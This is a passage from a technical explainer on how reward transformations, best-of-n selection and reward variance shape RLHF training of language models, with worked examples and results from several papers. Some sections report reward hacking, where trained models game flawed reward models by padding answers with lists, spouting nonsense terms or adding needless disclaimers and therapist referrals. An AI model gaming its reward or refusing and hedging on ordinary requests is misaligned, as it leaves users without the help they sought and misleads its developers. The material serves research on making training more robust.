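This formula depends only on the order of the rewards, so a strictly increasing transformation does not change each response's probability of winning. In the running example with $n=4$, A wins with probability 0.34, B with 0.42, C with 0.21 and D with 0.03, and the expected reward is 0.67. Raising A's reward to a million would not change these probabilities.

The size of the rewards also doesn't affect how far selection moves the output from the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, a formula that earlier work treated as exact. For $n=4$ the bound is 0.64, and the true value in the example is 0.59. They also show that the selected response beats a fresh sample from the reference policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 80% for $n=4$.

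Ties do make a difference. With the ceiling of 0.55, A and B get the same reward, so the method chooses between them at random, which lowers the expected true reward from 0.67 to 0.64. Ties can also arise by accident. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) stores rewards in a low-precision number format, and on average only 6% to 40% of the values in a prompt's pool are distinct, depending on the setup. According to the paper, ties can only lower the expected rank of the selected response.

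Selecting the best of $n$ responses requires generating all $n$ for every answer, so Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, fine-tune a model to imitate the selection. A simplified form of their objective is the usual KL-regularised objective, with the reward replaced by the logarithm of the probability that a sample from the reference model scores lower. The number of samples replaces β, and a larger $n$ corresponds to a weaker penalty. This training depends only on how the original reward orders responses, because the margins between scores are removed beforehand.

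Best-of-n selection can also supply the data for a reward model, where the selected response is the winner of a comparison and another sample is the loser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that, if the loser is an independent draw, the learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability of being the winner to its probability of being the loser. This reward puts responses in the same order as the true reward, but the gaps between them differ. In the running example with $n=4$, the learned rewards for A, B, C and D are 1.24, 0.73, −0.34 and −2.75. The gap between A and B grows from 0.3 to about 0.5, and the gap between C and D grows from 0.3 to about 2.4.

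### Limits of the theorem

The theorem compares the reference policy with the ideal policy, and training can make the model worse on the way from one to the other. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to a good response with a true reward of 0.9, 5% to a response with a true reward of 1, and 5% to one with a true reward of 0. Their training rewards are 0.1, 1 and 0, which are in the correct order. The average training reward is 0.14, so the good response has a negative advantage.

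Consider a simplified policy with one adjustable parameter per response, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those parameters. The first exact gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Training reward | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.043 |
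| Good | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.036 |
| Worthless | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.007 |

The good response's parameter falls much further than the worthless one's, because the model produces the good response much more often. After normalisation, the good response loses probability to both the perfect and the worthless one, and the expected true reward falls slightly. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference policy. With further training, the perfect response comes to dominate and the expected true reward recovers, but a developer who stops early may end up with a worse model. Razin and colleagues need additional conditions on the reward model, the initial policy and the strength of the KL penalty to prove that the true reward rises quickly during training.

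The size of the improvement also doesn't follow from the theorem. Dividing every reward in the running example by 100 preserves the order, but with β still at 0.5 the gain shrinks from 0.108 to about 0.001.

The theorem also requires the right order over all responses, including those the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose the running example has a fifth response, E, with a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of 0.001, and the other probabilities are reduced slightly so that the total remains 1. Suppose also that the reward model mistakenly gives E a score of 5. A pair of responses sampled from the reference policy would include E only about 0.2% of the time, so a test on such pairs would find almost no errors. Yet the ideal policy with β = 0.5 produces E 89% of the time, and the expected true reward falls from 0.44 to 0.06.

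Best-of-n selection limits the damage from such an error. It can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as before, so with four samples it returns E 0.4% of the time, however high the mistaken score, but with 1,000 samples it returns E 63% of the time. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this limit to bound how much ranking errors can reduce the win rate, the share of comparisons that the selected response wins against a reference sample. They show that selection achieves close to the best possible win rate when few pairs are misranked and $n$ is well chosen.

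They also prove that a low rate of ranking errors gives no similar guarantee for expected true reward. If a rare response is far better than all the others, misranking it affects few comparisons but can greatly lower the average true reward.

Accuracy over all pairs can therefore be a poor guide to how well selection will perform. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 samples, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. Taking more samples never makes the result worse if average true reward never falls as the score rises, but it can if average true reward falls near the top. In one simulation where this happened, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 83%. In their tests on public data with learned reward models, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

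## Why rewards with the same order can produce different models

The order of the rewards determines which of two responses is better. But training compares policies by their average reward, which also depends on how much the rewards differ between responses.

### Policies as lotteries

Suppose three responses to a prompt have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. One policy always gives the middle response, so its average reward is 0.6. Another gives the worst or the best response with equal probability, so its average is 0.5. Cubing the rewards keeps the responses in the same order, but it lowers the first policy's average to 0.216 and leaves the second's at 0.5, so the second policy now has the higher average.

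Economists call a choice with random outcomes a lottery. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a transformation preserves every comparison between the expected values of lotteries only if it preserves relative margins, so that $\tilde r = c\,r + d$ with $c>0$. To see why nothing weaker is enough, take any response $m$ and find the lottery between the best and the worst response that has the same expected reward as $m$. The best response must have probability

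$$p=\frac{r(m)-r(\text{worst})}{r(\text{best})-r(\text{worst})}.$$

A transformation that preserves all comparisons must leave this $p$ unchanged for every response. The adjusted reward of $m$ is then $\tilde r(\text{worst})+p\,[\tilde r(\text{best})-\tilde r(\text{worst})]$, which is a linear function of $r(m)$. In the example, cubing lowers $p$ from 0.6 to 0.216, so every lottery that gives the best response a probability between those two values ranks below $m$ before cubing and above it afterwards.

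If, for every quality threshold, one policy is at least as likely as another to exceed it, then its average reward is at least as high under any increasing transformation of the reward. The ideal policy under a correct ranking has this advantage over the reference policy, which is why training on any correctly ordered reward improves the model. Two different trained policies usually can't be ranked this way, because each is more likely than the other to exceed some thresholds.

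*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the classical result to tasks with many steps. The paper proves that preferences between lotteries over sequences of actions determine the total reward of each possible sequence up to a positive scale factor and a constant. It also shows that error-free comparisons of single sequences reveal only their order, which is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes involve chance. Comparisons with errors can reveal more, because under the Bradley-Terry model the gap in reward between two responses can be calculated from how often annotators pick the worse one. This requires unlimited data and errors that follow the model's formula exactly.

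The KL penalty makes the ideal policy more sensitive still. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z,$$

so at a fixed β, two rewards lead to the same ideal policy only if they differ by a constant. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Cubing the rewards in the four-response running example, with β = 0.5, has this effect:

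| Response | Reference policy | Ideal policy, original rewards | Ideal policy, cubed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 23% | 28% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| D | 40% | 22% | 27% |

Both ideal policies have an average original reward of about 0.55, but the second produces more of the best response and more of the worst. Cubing positive rewards is a convex transformation, meaning that its slope increases with the reward. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) explains that in economics, a convex function describes someone who likes risk, while a concave function, whose slope decreases, describes someone who avoids it.

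### The log-sigmoid transformation

Since infinitely many transformations preserve the order, an engineer needs a reason to choose one. Wang and colleagues derive theirs from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The trained model should then produce what the reference policy would produce, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this target policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)$. To control how strongly training favours good responses, they add an exponent:

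$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training on an adjusted reward $u$ leads to an ideal policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$. The two match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so

$$u(y)=\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

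where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference response. The subtraction also removes the arbitrary constant $C(x)$.

This function is strictly increasing, so it preserves strict order. Its slope equals the probability that the response loses to the reference, so it is close to 1 for very poor responses, 0.5 for a response as good as the reference, and 0.01 for one that wins 99% of the time. The same increase in the original reward therefore raises the transformed reward much more for a bad response than for a good one.

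Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference. But the raw scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1, training on them multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The contrast grows as β shrinks, and at β = 0.1 the raw scores give a factor of more than ten billion, while the transformed ones give about 1.09. A learned reward model is unlikely to distinguish such similar responses reliably, so much of the shift produced by the raw scores would reflect noise.

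To test the transformation, Wang and colleagues used two public datasets from the AI company Anthropic, one with 44,000 comparisons of responses by helpfulness and one with 42,000 by harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on half of each dataset and used the other half to fine-tune a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For harmlessness, the reference response was a variation of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they set $r_{\text{ref}}$ to the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the model's responses to the prompt. They repeated the training with several strengths of the KL penalty.

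One judge was a larger reward model not used in training, and another was a larger PaLM 2 model that picked the better of two responses. The models trained on transformed rewards did better according to both judges at every distance from the reference policy. The larger reward model was trained on the same dataset as the smaller one and may share some of its errors, so PaLM 2 is the more independent judge.

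The transformation also reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Models trained on the raw helpfulness score increasingly formatted their answers as lists. Those trained on the raw harmlessness score often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both patterns were much less common with the transformed reward. At a similar KL divergence, models trained on the transformed reward also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores.

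The gains required both parts of the transformation. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score did worse than using the raw scores. Skipping the subtraction amounts to using a reference of zero for every prompt. That is too low for some prompts, where the reward flattens before the responses have become good, and too high for others, where the transformed reward is almost a straight line.

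### Bounded rewards and reward hacking

A later test was less favourable to the log-sigmoid. Fu and colleagues compared several transformations on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used PPO, a policy gradient method that trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the baseline. After one pass through about 33,000 training examples, another language model compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before PPO. The table gives the trained model's win rates, corrected for length, where 50% means no improvement.

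| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised with its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 with its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score kept raising the model's reward while its win rate collapsed. The model answered one request for a presentation on chip design with meaningless strings of technical and aerospace terms. Training with the log-sigmoid prevented most of this damage but left the model slightly worse than before training. The sigmoid, which Fu and colleagues recommend, produced the best model.

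The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit, while the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The sigmoid is steepest for responses that score close to the reference, as most do at the start of training, and it flattens at high scores, where the reward model is least reliable. In their tests, the reward model's estimate of how often a response beats the reference tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but tracked them poorly above that.

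Bounding the reward also helps when the ranking is wrong. The worthless response E mistakenly scored 5, so the ideal policy with β = 0.5 produced it 89% of the time. If an engineer subtracts C's score of 0.5 from every score and applies the sigmoid, E still ranks first, with a reward of 0.99, but the ideal policy produces it only 0.3% of the time. A reward between 0 and 1 can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 here.

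The sigmoid bounds the reward but also compresses the useful margins between A, B, C and D, so the expected true reward rises only from 0.44 to 0.46. Reducing β to 0.1 raises it to 0.51, but then E appears 12% of the time. A sufficiently strong KL penalty is therefore still necessary with a bounded reward.

Bounding may help partly because it makes the rewards smaller. At any given moment, standardising the scores and rescaling them to the range 0 to 1 are both linear transformations, so they preserve relative margins. Yet standardising produced a win rate near zero, while rescaling produced 67%. The main difference is that rescaling divides by the whole range of scores, which makes the rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking. The shape of the transformation seems to matter too, because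 in a second pass through the data the win rate fell with the rescaled rewards but stayed high with the sigmoid.

The results vary with the model and the training method. With PPO, the sigmoid prevented collapses in Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse even with raw rewards. With GRPO, which has no critic and already cancels differences in scale, the sigmoid raised Llama's final win rate from 52% to about 62%, while Qwen did slightly better with raw rewards (84% against 81%). Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has little effect on the best win rate reached during training. Mainly, it keeps the model good for longer, so the developer does not have to stop training at exactly the right time.

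Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounding rewards to the critic, which has trouble predicting very large rewards. They prove an upper limit on the variance of the totals the critic must predict, but with their experimental settings this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A stable critic cannot be the whole explanation, because bounds help even when the language model isn't trained. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests ARGS, which uses a reward model to steer an unchanged language model, Qwen3-8B, as it writes each token. With unlimited rewards and strong steering, the average reward rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the comparison fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this. A cap preserves only weak order because it can tie the highest rewards, but in this case those ties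 did less harm than steering by the uncapped rewards.

### Adding rewards for several goals

The log-sigmoid turns each reward into the logarithm of a probability, so adding the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the logarithm of the product of two probabilities. If the two judgements are independent for a given response, that product is the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless. Training on the sum therefore favours responses that are likely to be both.

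In the earlier example, the balanced response beats a reference with probability 0.9 on each goal, and the lopsided one does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have equal totals, so training with β = 1 leaves the ratio between the two responses' probabilities unchanged. With transformed rewards and the same β, the combined probability is 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the lopsided one, so training makes the balanced response about 1.8 times as likely relative to the other as it was before.

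Wang and colleagues tested this on the same two goals, counting a response as a win only if it scored above the starting model's median on both. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. The transformed sum won more often, both in fine-tuning and in selecting the best of up to 191 samples. It also won more often when the model had moved only a little from the reference policy, where there is hardly any reward hacking to prevent. This suggests that the way the rewards are combined matters apart from its effect on reward hacking.

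The choice of reference responses, rather than a set of weights, determines how much each goal counts. If the reference for helpfulness is easy to beat, the helpfulness reward soon levels off as responses improve, and training concentrates on harmlessness. The independence assumption may not hold for every pair of goals. Balashankar and colleagues also point out that requiring every goal to be met heavily penalises a response that is weak on any of them.

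Maura-Rivero and colleagues take a similar approach with a function from economics. They set a threshold for an acceptable reward, multiply any shortfall below it by a penalty factor, and make each further point above it add less than the one before. In their main experiment, they transformed only the harmlessness reward, doubling negative values and replacing positive values $r$ with $\log(1+r)$, and then added the raw helpfulness reward. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on this total and compared it with a model trained on the sum of the two raw rewards, using a larger Gemma model as the judge.

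The new model won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, excluding ties. Its advantage on harmlessness is smaller when ties are counted, because they made up more than half of those comparisons. The model trained on the plain sum had learned to add disclaimers to almost anything. For example, it answered a question about hot dog toppings by explaining that it was not a doctor.

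They then removed each part of the transformation in turn. Without the doubled penalty, the win rate on helpfulness fell to 7%, because the model often avoided answering. Without the logarithm, the model won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, so the diminishing returns mattered much less than the penalty. Both versions preserve the order of the harmlessness rewards, so ranking responses by that reward alone would not distinguish them. They note that the results depend on the chosen settings and that they tested only a small model.

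### Replacing rewards with quantiles

The InfAlign method of Balashankar and colleagues discards the original margins altogether. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the response's chance of beating a random one from the reference policy. They prove three properties of this step, which they call calibration:

- A response with a higher reward never gets a lower quantile. The order is strict for responses that the reference policy can produce.
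- Applying any strictly increasing transformation beforehand makes no difference. Raw, cubed and sigmoid-transformed rewards all have the same quantiles.
- If no two responses tie, the quantiles of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model.

The margin between two responses now depends on how many reference responses rank between them. This makes margins comparable across prompts, even though raw scores often are not. For each of ten prompts, Balashankar and colleagues plotted the scores of 100 responses against their ranks, and the curves differed widely between prompts.

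The average quantile of a policy's responses equals its win rate against the reference policy, so a developer who wants the highest win rate for a given KL penalty should train on quantiles. In the running example, training on quantiles with β = 0.5 gives A, B, C and D ideal probabilities of 21%, 31%, 29% and 19%. B is now the most likely response because its lead over C has grown from 0.1 to 0.25.

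One drawback of this choice is that training ignores how much better a rare excellent response is. Even if A were a thousand times better than B, its quantile would still be 0.95. The method also estimates quantiles from a fixed set of samples, so every response that beats all of them gets the same value of 1. As the model improves, more of its responses may reach that limit, and the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

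Balashankar and colleagues report that calibration also makes reward models more robust. They added the word "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data and a refusal to the start of those in the harmlessness data. The calibrated models were more accurate on test data where these phrases appeared in the worse responses instead. If accuracy means the share of pairs ranked correctly, exact calibration cannot explain the gain, because it does not change the order of responses to the same prompt. The gain would have to come from how they trained or estimated the calibrated models.

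The even spread has a further use. The constant $Z$ in the formula for the ideal policy is normally impossible to compute, but for quantiles it is an average over the range from 0 to 1:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1).$$

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses this to train on one response at a time. Since $Z$ is known, the method can calculate how much more or less likely each response should become and adjust the model towards that target. Estimating $Z$ from samples instead would take about $10^{40}$ samples, by the paper's calculation, for normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1. On a set of programming problems, the method raised the average share of tests passed by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimisation. The paper also shows that $Z$ can still be computed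 if a developer applies another transformation to the quantiles.

### When the system picks one of several samples

Such a second transformation is useful when a developer plans to sample several responses and return the best. Selecting the best response depends only on the order of the rewards, but the best policy to sample from depends on the margins used to train it. In the earlier example, one policy always earns 0.6 and the other earns 0 or 1 with equal chance. With a single sample, the first is better on average. With the best of four, the second earns 1 unless all four samples earn 0, so its average is 0.94. If an attacker instead asks four times and keeps the worst answer, the second policy's average falls to 0.06, far below the first policy's 0.6.

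InfAlign therefore aims for the highest win rate after the selection step. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any such procedure, ordinary KL-regularised training gives the best policy if the reward is transformed in the right way. For the best of four samples, they found that $e^{10u}$ works almost as well as the best transformation they could compute, where $u$ is the response's quantile. Raising the quantile from 0.9 to 1 then increases the reward about 55 times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Against an attacker who keeps the worst of four, they use $-e^{-10u}$, which mainly rewards avoiding the lowest quantiles. Both functions are strictly increasing, so they rank the responses identically, but they train the model to behave differently.

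Because the quantiles have the same distribution for every model, the researchers could compare transformations on a simple mathematical model before training. They then fine-tuned a version of PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. When both the trained and the reference model returned the best of four samples, the transformed quantiles improved the win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, compared with the strongest competing method. When both returned the worst of four, the improvement was up to 5% for harmlessness. With only one sample per prompt, plain quantiles did better than competing methods on both Anthropic datasets and about as well on summaries.

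## Why rewards with the same order can train at different speeds

The ideal policy is the one training would reach if it ran to completion. Developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, partly because longer training gives the model more chances to exploit flaws in the reward model. The model's quality when they stop depends on how fast it improved, and two rewards with the same order can improve it at very different speeds.

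### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards of the policy's likely responses are spread for one prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)^2\Big].$$

In the second form, $y$ and $y'$ are two responses sampled independently from the policy. Their average squared margin expands to $2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2]-2\,(\mathbb{E}[r])^2$, which is twice the reward variance. Reward variance therefore depends on the size of the margins, whereas accuracy depends only on their signs.

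In the running example, the reward variance under the reference policy is 0.0504. If we divide each reward's distance from 0.5 by 100, the rewards of A, B, C and D become 0.504, 0.501, 0.500 and 0.497. All six pairs keep their order, so accuracy is still 100%, but the variance falls by a factor of 10,000, to about 0.000005. Dividing by a larger number can bring the variance as close to zero as we like.

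Multiplying the rewards by 100 would undo this change. However, rescaling to a fixed range does not help if the largest differences in reward involve responses that the policy almost never produces. Suppose the reference policy also produces an outstanding response once in a million samples. A reward model assigns it a reward of 1 and assigns A, B, C and D rewards of 0.009, 0.006, 0.005 and 0.002. The ranking is correct and the rewards span almost the whole range from 0 to 1, but their variance is only about 0.000006.

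### Why low variance slows training

In the simplified policy with one adjustable parameter per response, the first step changes each parameter in proportion to probability times advantage. In the running example, the sizes of these changes add up to 0.192. This sum cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward, here 0.224. Dividing all the margins by 100 divides both the sum and the standard deviation by 100, so the policy moves in the same direction at a hundredth of the speed.

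In a real language model, responses share parameters and the limit is looser. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient for a prompt has length at most

$$6\,L\,J\;\text{Var}^{1/3},$$

where $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens and $J$ measures how strongly the model's token scores react to a change in its parameters. The proof splits the responses into two sets. Responses whose reward lies within a distance $c$ of the average have small advantages, and together they contribute at most $2LJc$. The remaining responses can have large advantages, but they are rare. Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\text{Var}/c^2$, and their contribution to $4LJ\,\text{Var}/c^2$. Choosing $c=\text{Var}^{1/3}$ gives the bound.

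A small gradient at the start would do little harm if it grew quickly. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the variance can grow at a rate of at most $24L^2J^2\,\text{Var}^{4/3}$. A small variance therefore also grows slowly, and the parameters stay near their starting values for a long time. This leads to their first theorem:

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{K}{\big(\text{average Var}\big)^{1/3}}.$$

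Here $t_\gamma$ is the training time needed to raise the expected reward for a prompt by γ. The average runs over the training prompts and uses the variance under the starting policy. The factor $K$ depends on γ, $L$, $J$ and the strength of the KL penalty. The theorem holds for any reward used to measure progress, so it limits how fast both the true reward and the training reward can rise. Reducing the variance by a factor of 10,000 raises the minimum time about 22-fold, or 100-fold for the simplified policy, where the exponent is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

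The theorem only sets a minimum training time, so low variance implies slow training, but high variance does not guarantee fast training. For example, adding random noise to a reward model's scores would raise the variance without improving the policy. The bound also weakens if $J$ grows during training, which can happen in a neural network, but the experiments below show no sign that this growth makes up for low variance.

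Larger steps do not easily solve this problem. The standard optimiser, Adam, rescales the update for a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt with low reward variance still contributes little compared with the others. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant also multiplies the sampling noise, and in preliminary tests it did not change the trends that Razin and colleagues observed. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which evens out the prompts' contributions, but *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns that in image generation this can amplify meaningless reward differences and lead to reward hacking. Yang and colleagues instead widen the spread of rewards within each group under constraints that preserve their order.

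Low reward variance is common when the starting model almost always fails in the same way. In 2023, Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets, and reward-based training barely improved the responses to them. Training briefly on example answers first helped. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts led to 96% of the reward reached with the full set of examples.

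### How a mostly wrong ranking can train faster

The second theorem of Razin and colleagues compares two reward models for the same prompt and starting policy. One ranks every pair of responses correctly, and the other ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training with the accurate model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount γ, but training with the inaccurate one achieves this within a time proportional to $1/\pi(y^+)$, where $\pi(y^+)$ is the starting probability of a sufficiently good response $y^+$.

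The accurate model ranks all the responses correctly but gives them rewards within a tiny interval. The inaccurate model gives $y^+$ a reward of 1 and all other responses rewards close to zero, in the wrong order. If $y^+$ is the best response, the inaccurate model ranks only the pairs that include $y^+$ correctly. With $N$ responses, these are $2/N$ of all pairs, or 0.2% for a thousand responses.

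In the running example, the inaccurate reward is 1 for A, 0 for B, 0.03 for C and 0.06 for D, so it ranks only three of the six pairs correctly. But at the start of training, it increases the expected true reward about 42 times as fast as the correct rewards do when their margins are divided by 100. At their original scale, the correct rewards increase it about 2.4 times as fast as the inaccurate reward does.

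This theorem assumes the simplified policy, exact gradients and a weak KL penalty. The simplified policy has one parameter per response, so reinforcing $y^+$ does not also reinforce similar but worse texts, whereas in a real model it might. With exact gradients, $y^+$ affects every update, even if a developer would need millions of samples to see it once. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so at nearly every level some rewards train quickly and others slowly. The theorem therefore does not imply that accuracy is a disadvantage.

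### Experiments with a perfectly accurate reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on example answers and then on rewards. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They took about 41,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used 80% to train reward models and the rest to train the policy.

The share of training comparisons that came from the policy's own responses ranged from 0% to 100% across five reward models. A sixth copied the true reward but multiplied it by 0.001 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking but shrank the margins on those prompts nearly to zero. The policy gradient method was RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Each prompt had two responses, so the advantage was the difference between their rewards,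 and the average squared advantage was twice the reward variance.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
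| True reward, margins shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Before training, the researchers scaled each reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of that reward's total variance that lies within prompts. For the true reward, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which do not help the policy choose between responses to a given prompt.

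The perfectly accurate reward with shrunken margins raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first pass through the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Accurate rewards also moved the policy less from its starting point for the same gain in true reward.

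The researchers then measured how well each property of a reward predicted the rise in true reward after one epoch, which was half a pass through the prompts. They repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with different example answers for the initial fine-tuning, and with another reward model as the true reward. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The last column averages the variance with the accuracy on both kinds of responses.

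| Setting | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, example answers from UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Variance alone predicted the rise in true reward well only in the first setting. It better predicted the rise in the training reward, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98, as the theory would suggest. Each correlation was computed from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be perfectly accurate but slow to train with. Including this model lowers the correlations for accuracy, and they note that the relationship can look different with other reward models.

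### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance is an average over the policy's own responses, so the same reward can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. The third theorem of Razin and colleagues uses this fact. Suppose one reward gives a high score to a good response $y_1$ and the same low score to every other response, and a second reward does the same for another good response, $y_2$. A policy that often produces $y_1$ and almost never $y_2$ learns quickly from the first reward and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often produces $y_2$ and almost never $y_1$, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward.

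The researchers also trained six policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs. Its first row shows each reward model's score on RewardBench, which measures ranking accuracy.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
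| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

For the three smaller policies, the best reward model changes from one policy to the next. For the three larger policies, the reward model with the highest benchmark score came first each time, although its lead in the last row is within the variation between runs. The benchmark was therefore of some use here, but it would have misled a developer training Llama-3.2-1B, for which the third-ranked reward model was clearly the best.

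RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and training with it produced the largest gain in the reward being trained on. It never produced the largest gain in true reward, because it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other reward models. Even together, variance and accuracy don't always predict which reward model will produce the larger gain in true reward. For Pythia-1B, the two GRM models were equally accurate on the policy's responses, but the one with the higher variance produced the smaller gain.

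### Ranking errors that speed up training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that speed also depends on which responses have the wide margins. It covers policies that get stuck on mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and 69 bad ones have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1% each. The average reward is −0.44, so both the best and mediocre responses have large positive advantages. But the simplified policy produces the mediocre response 30 times as often as the best one, so the mediocre response's parameter grows about 26 times as fast, and after normalisation the best response loses probability.

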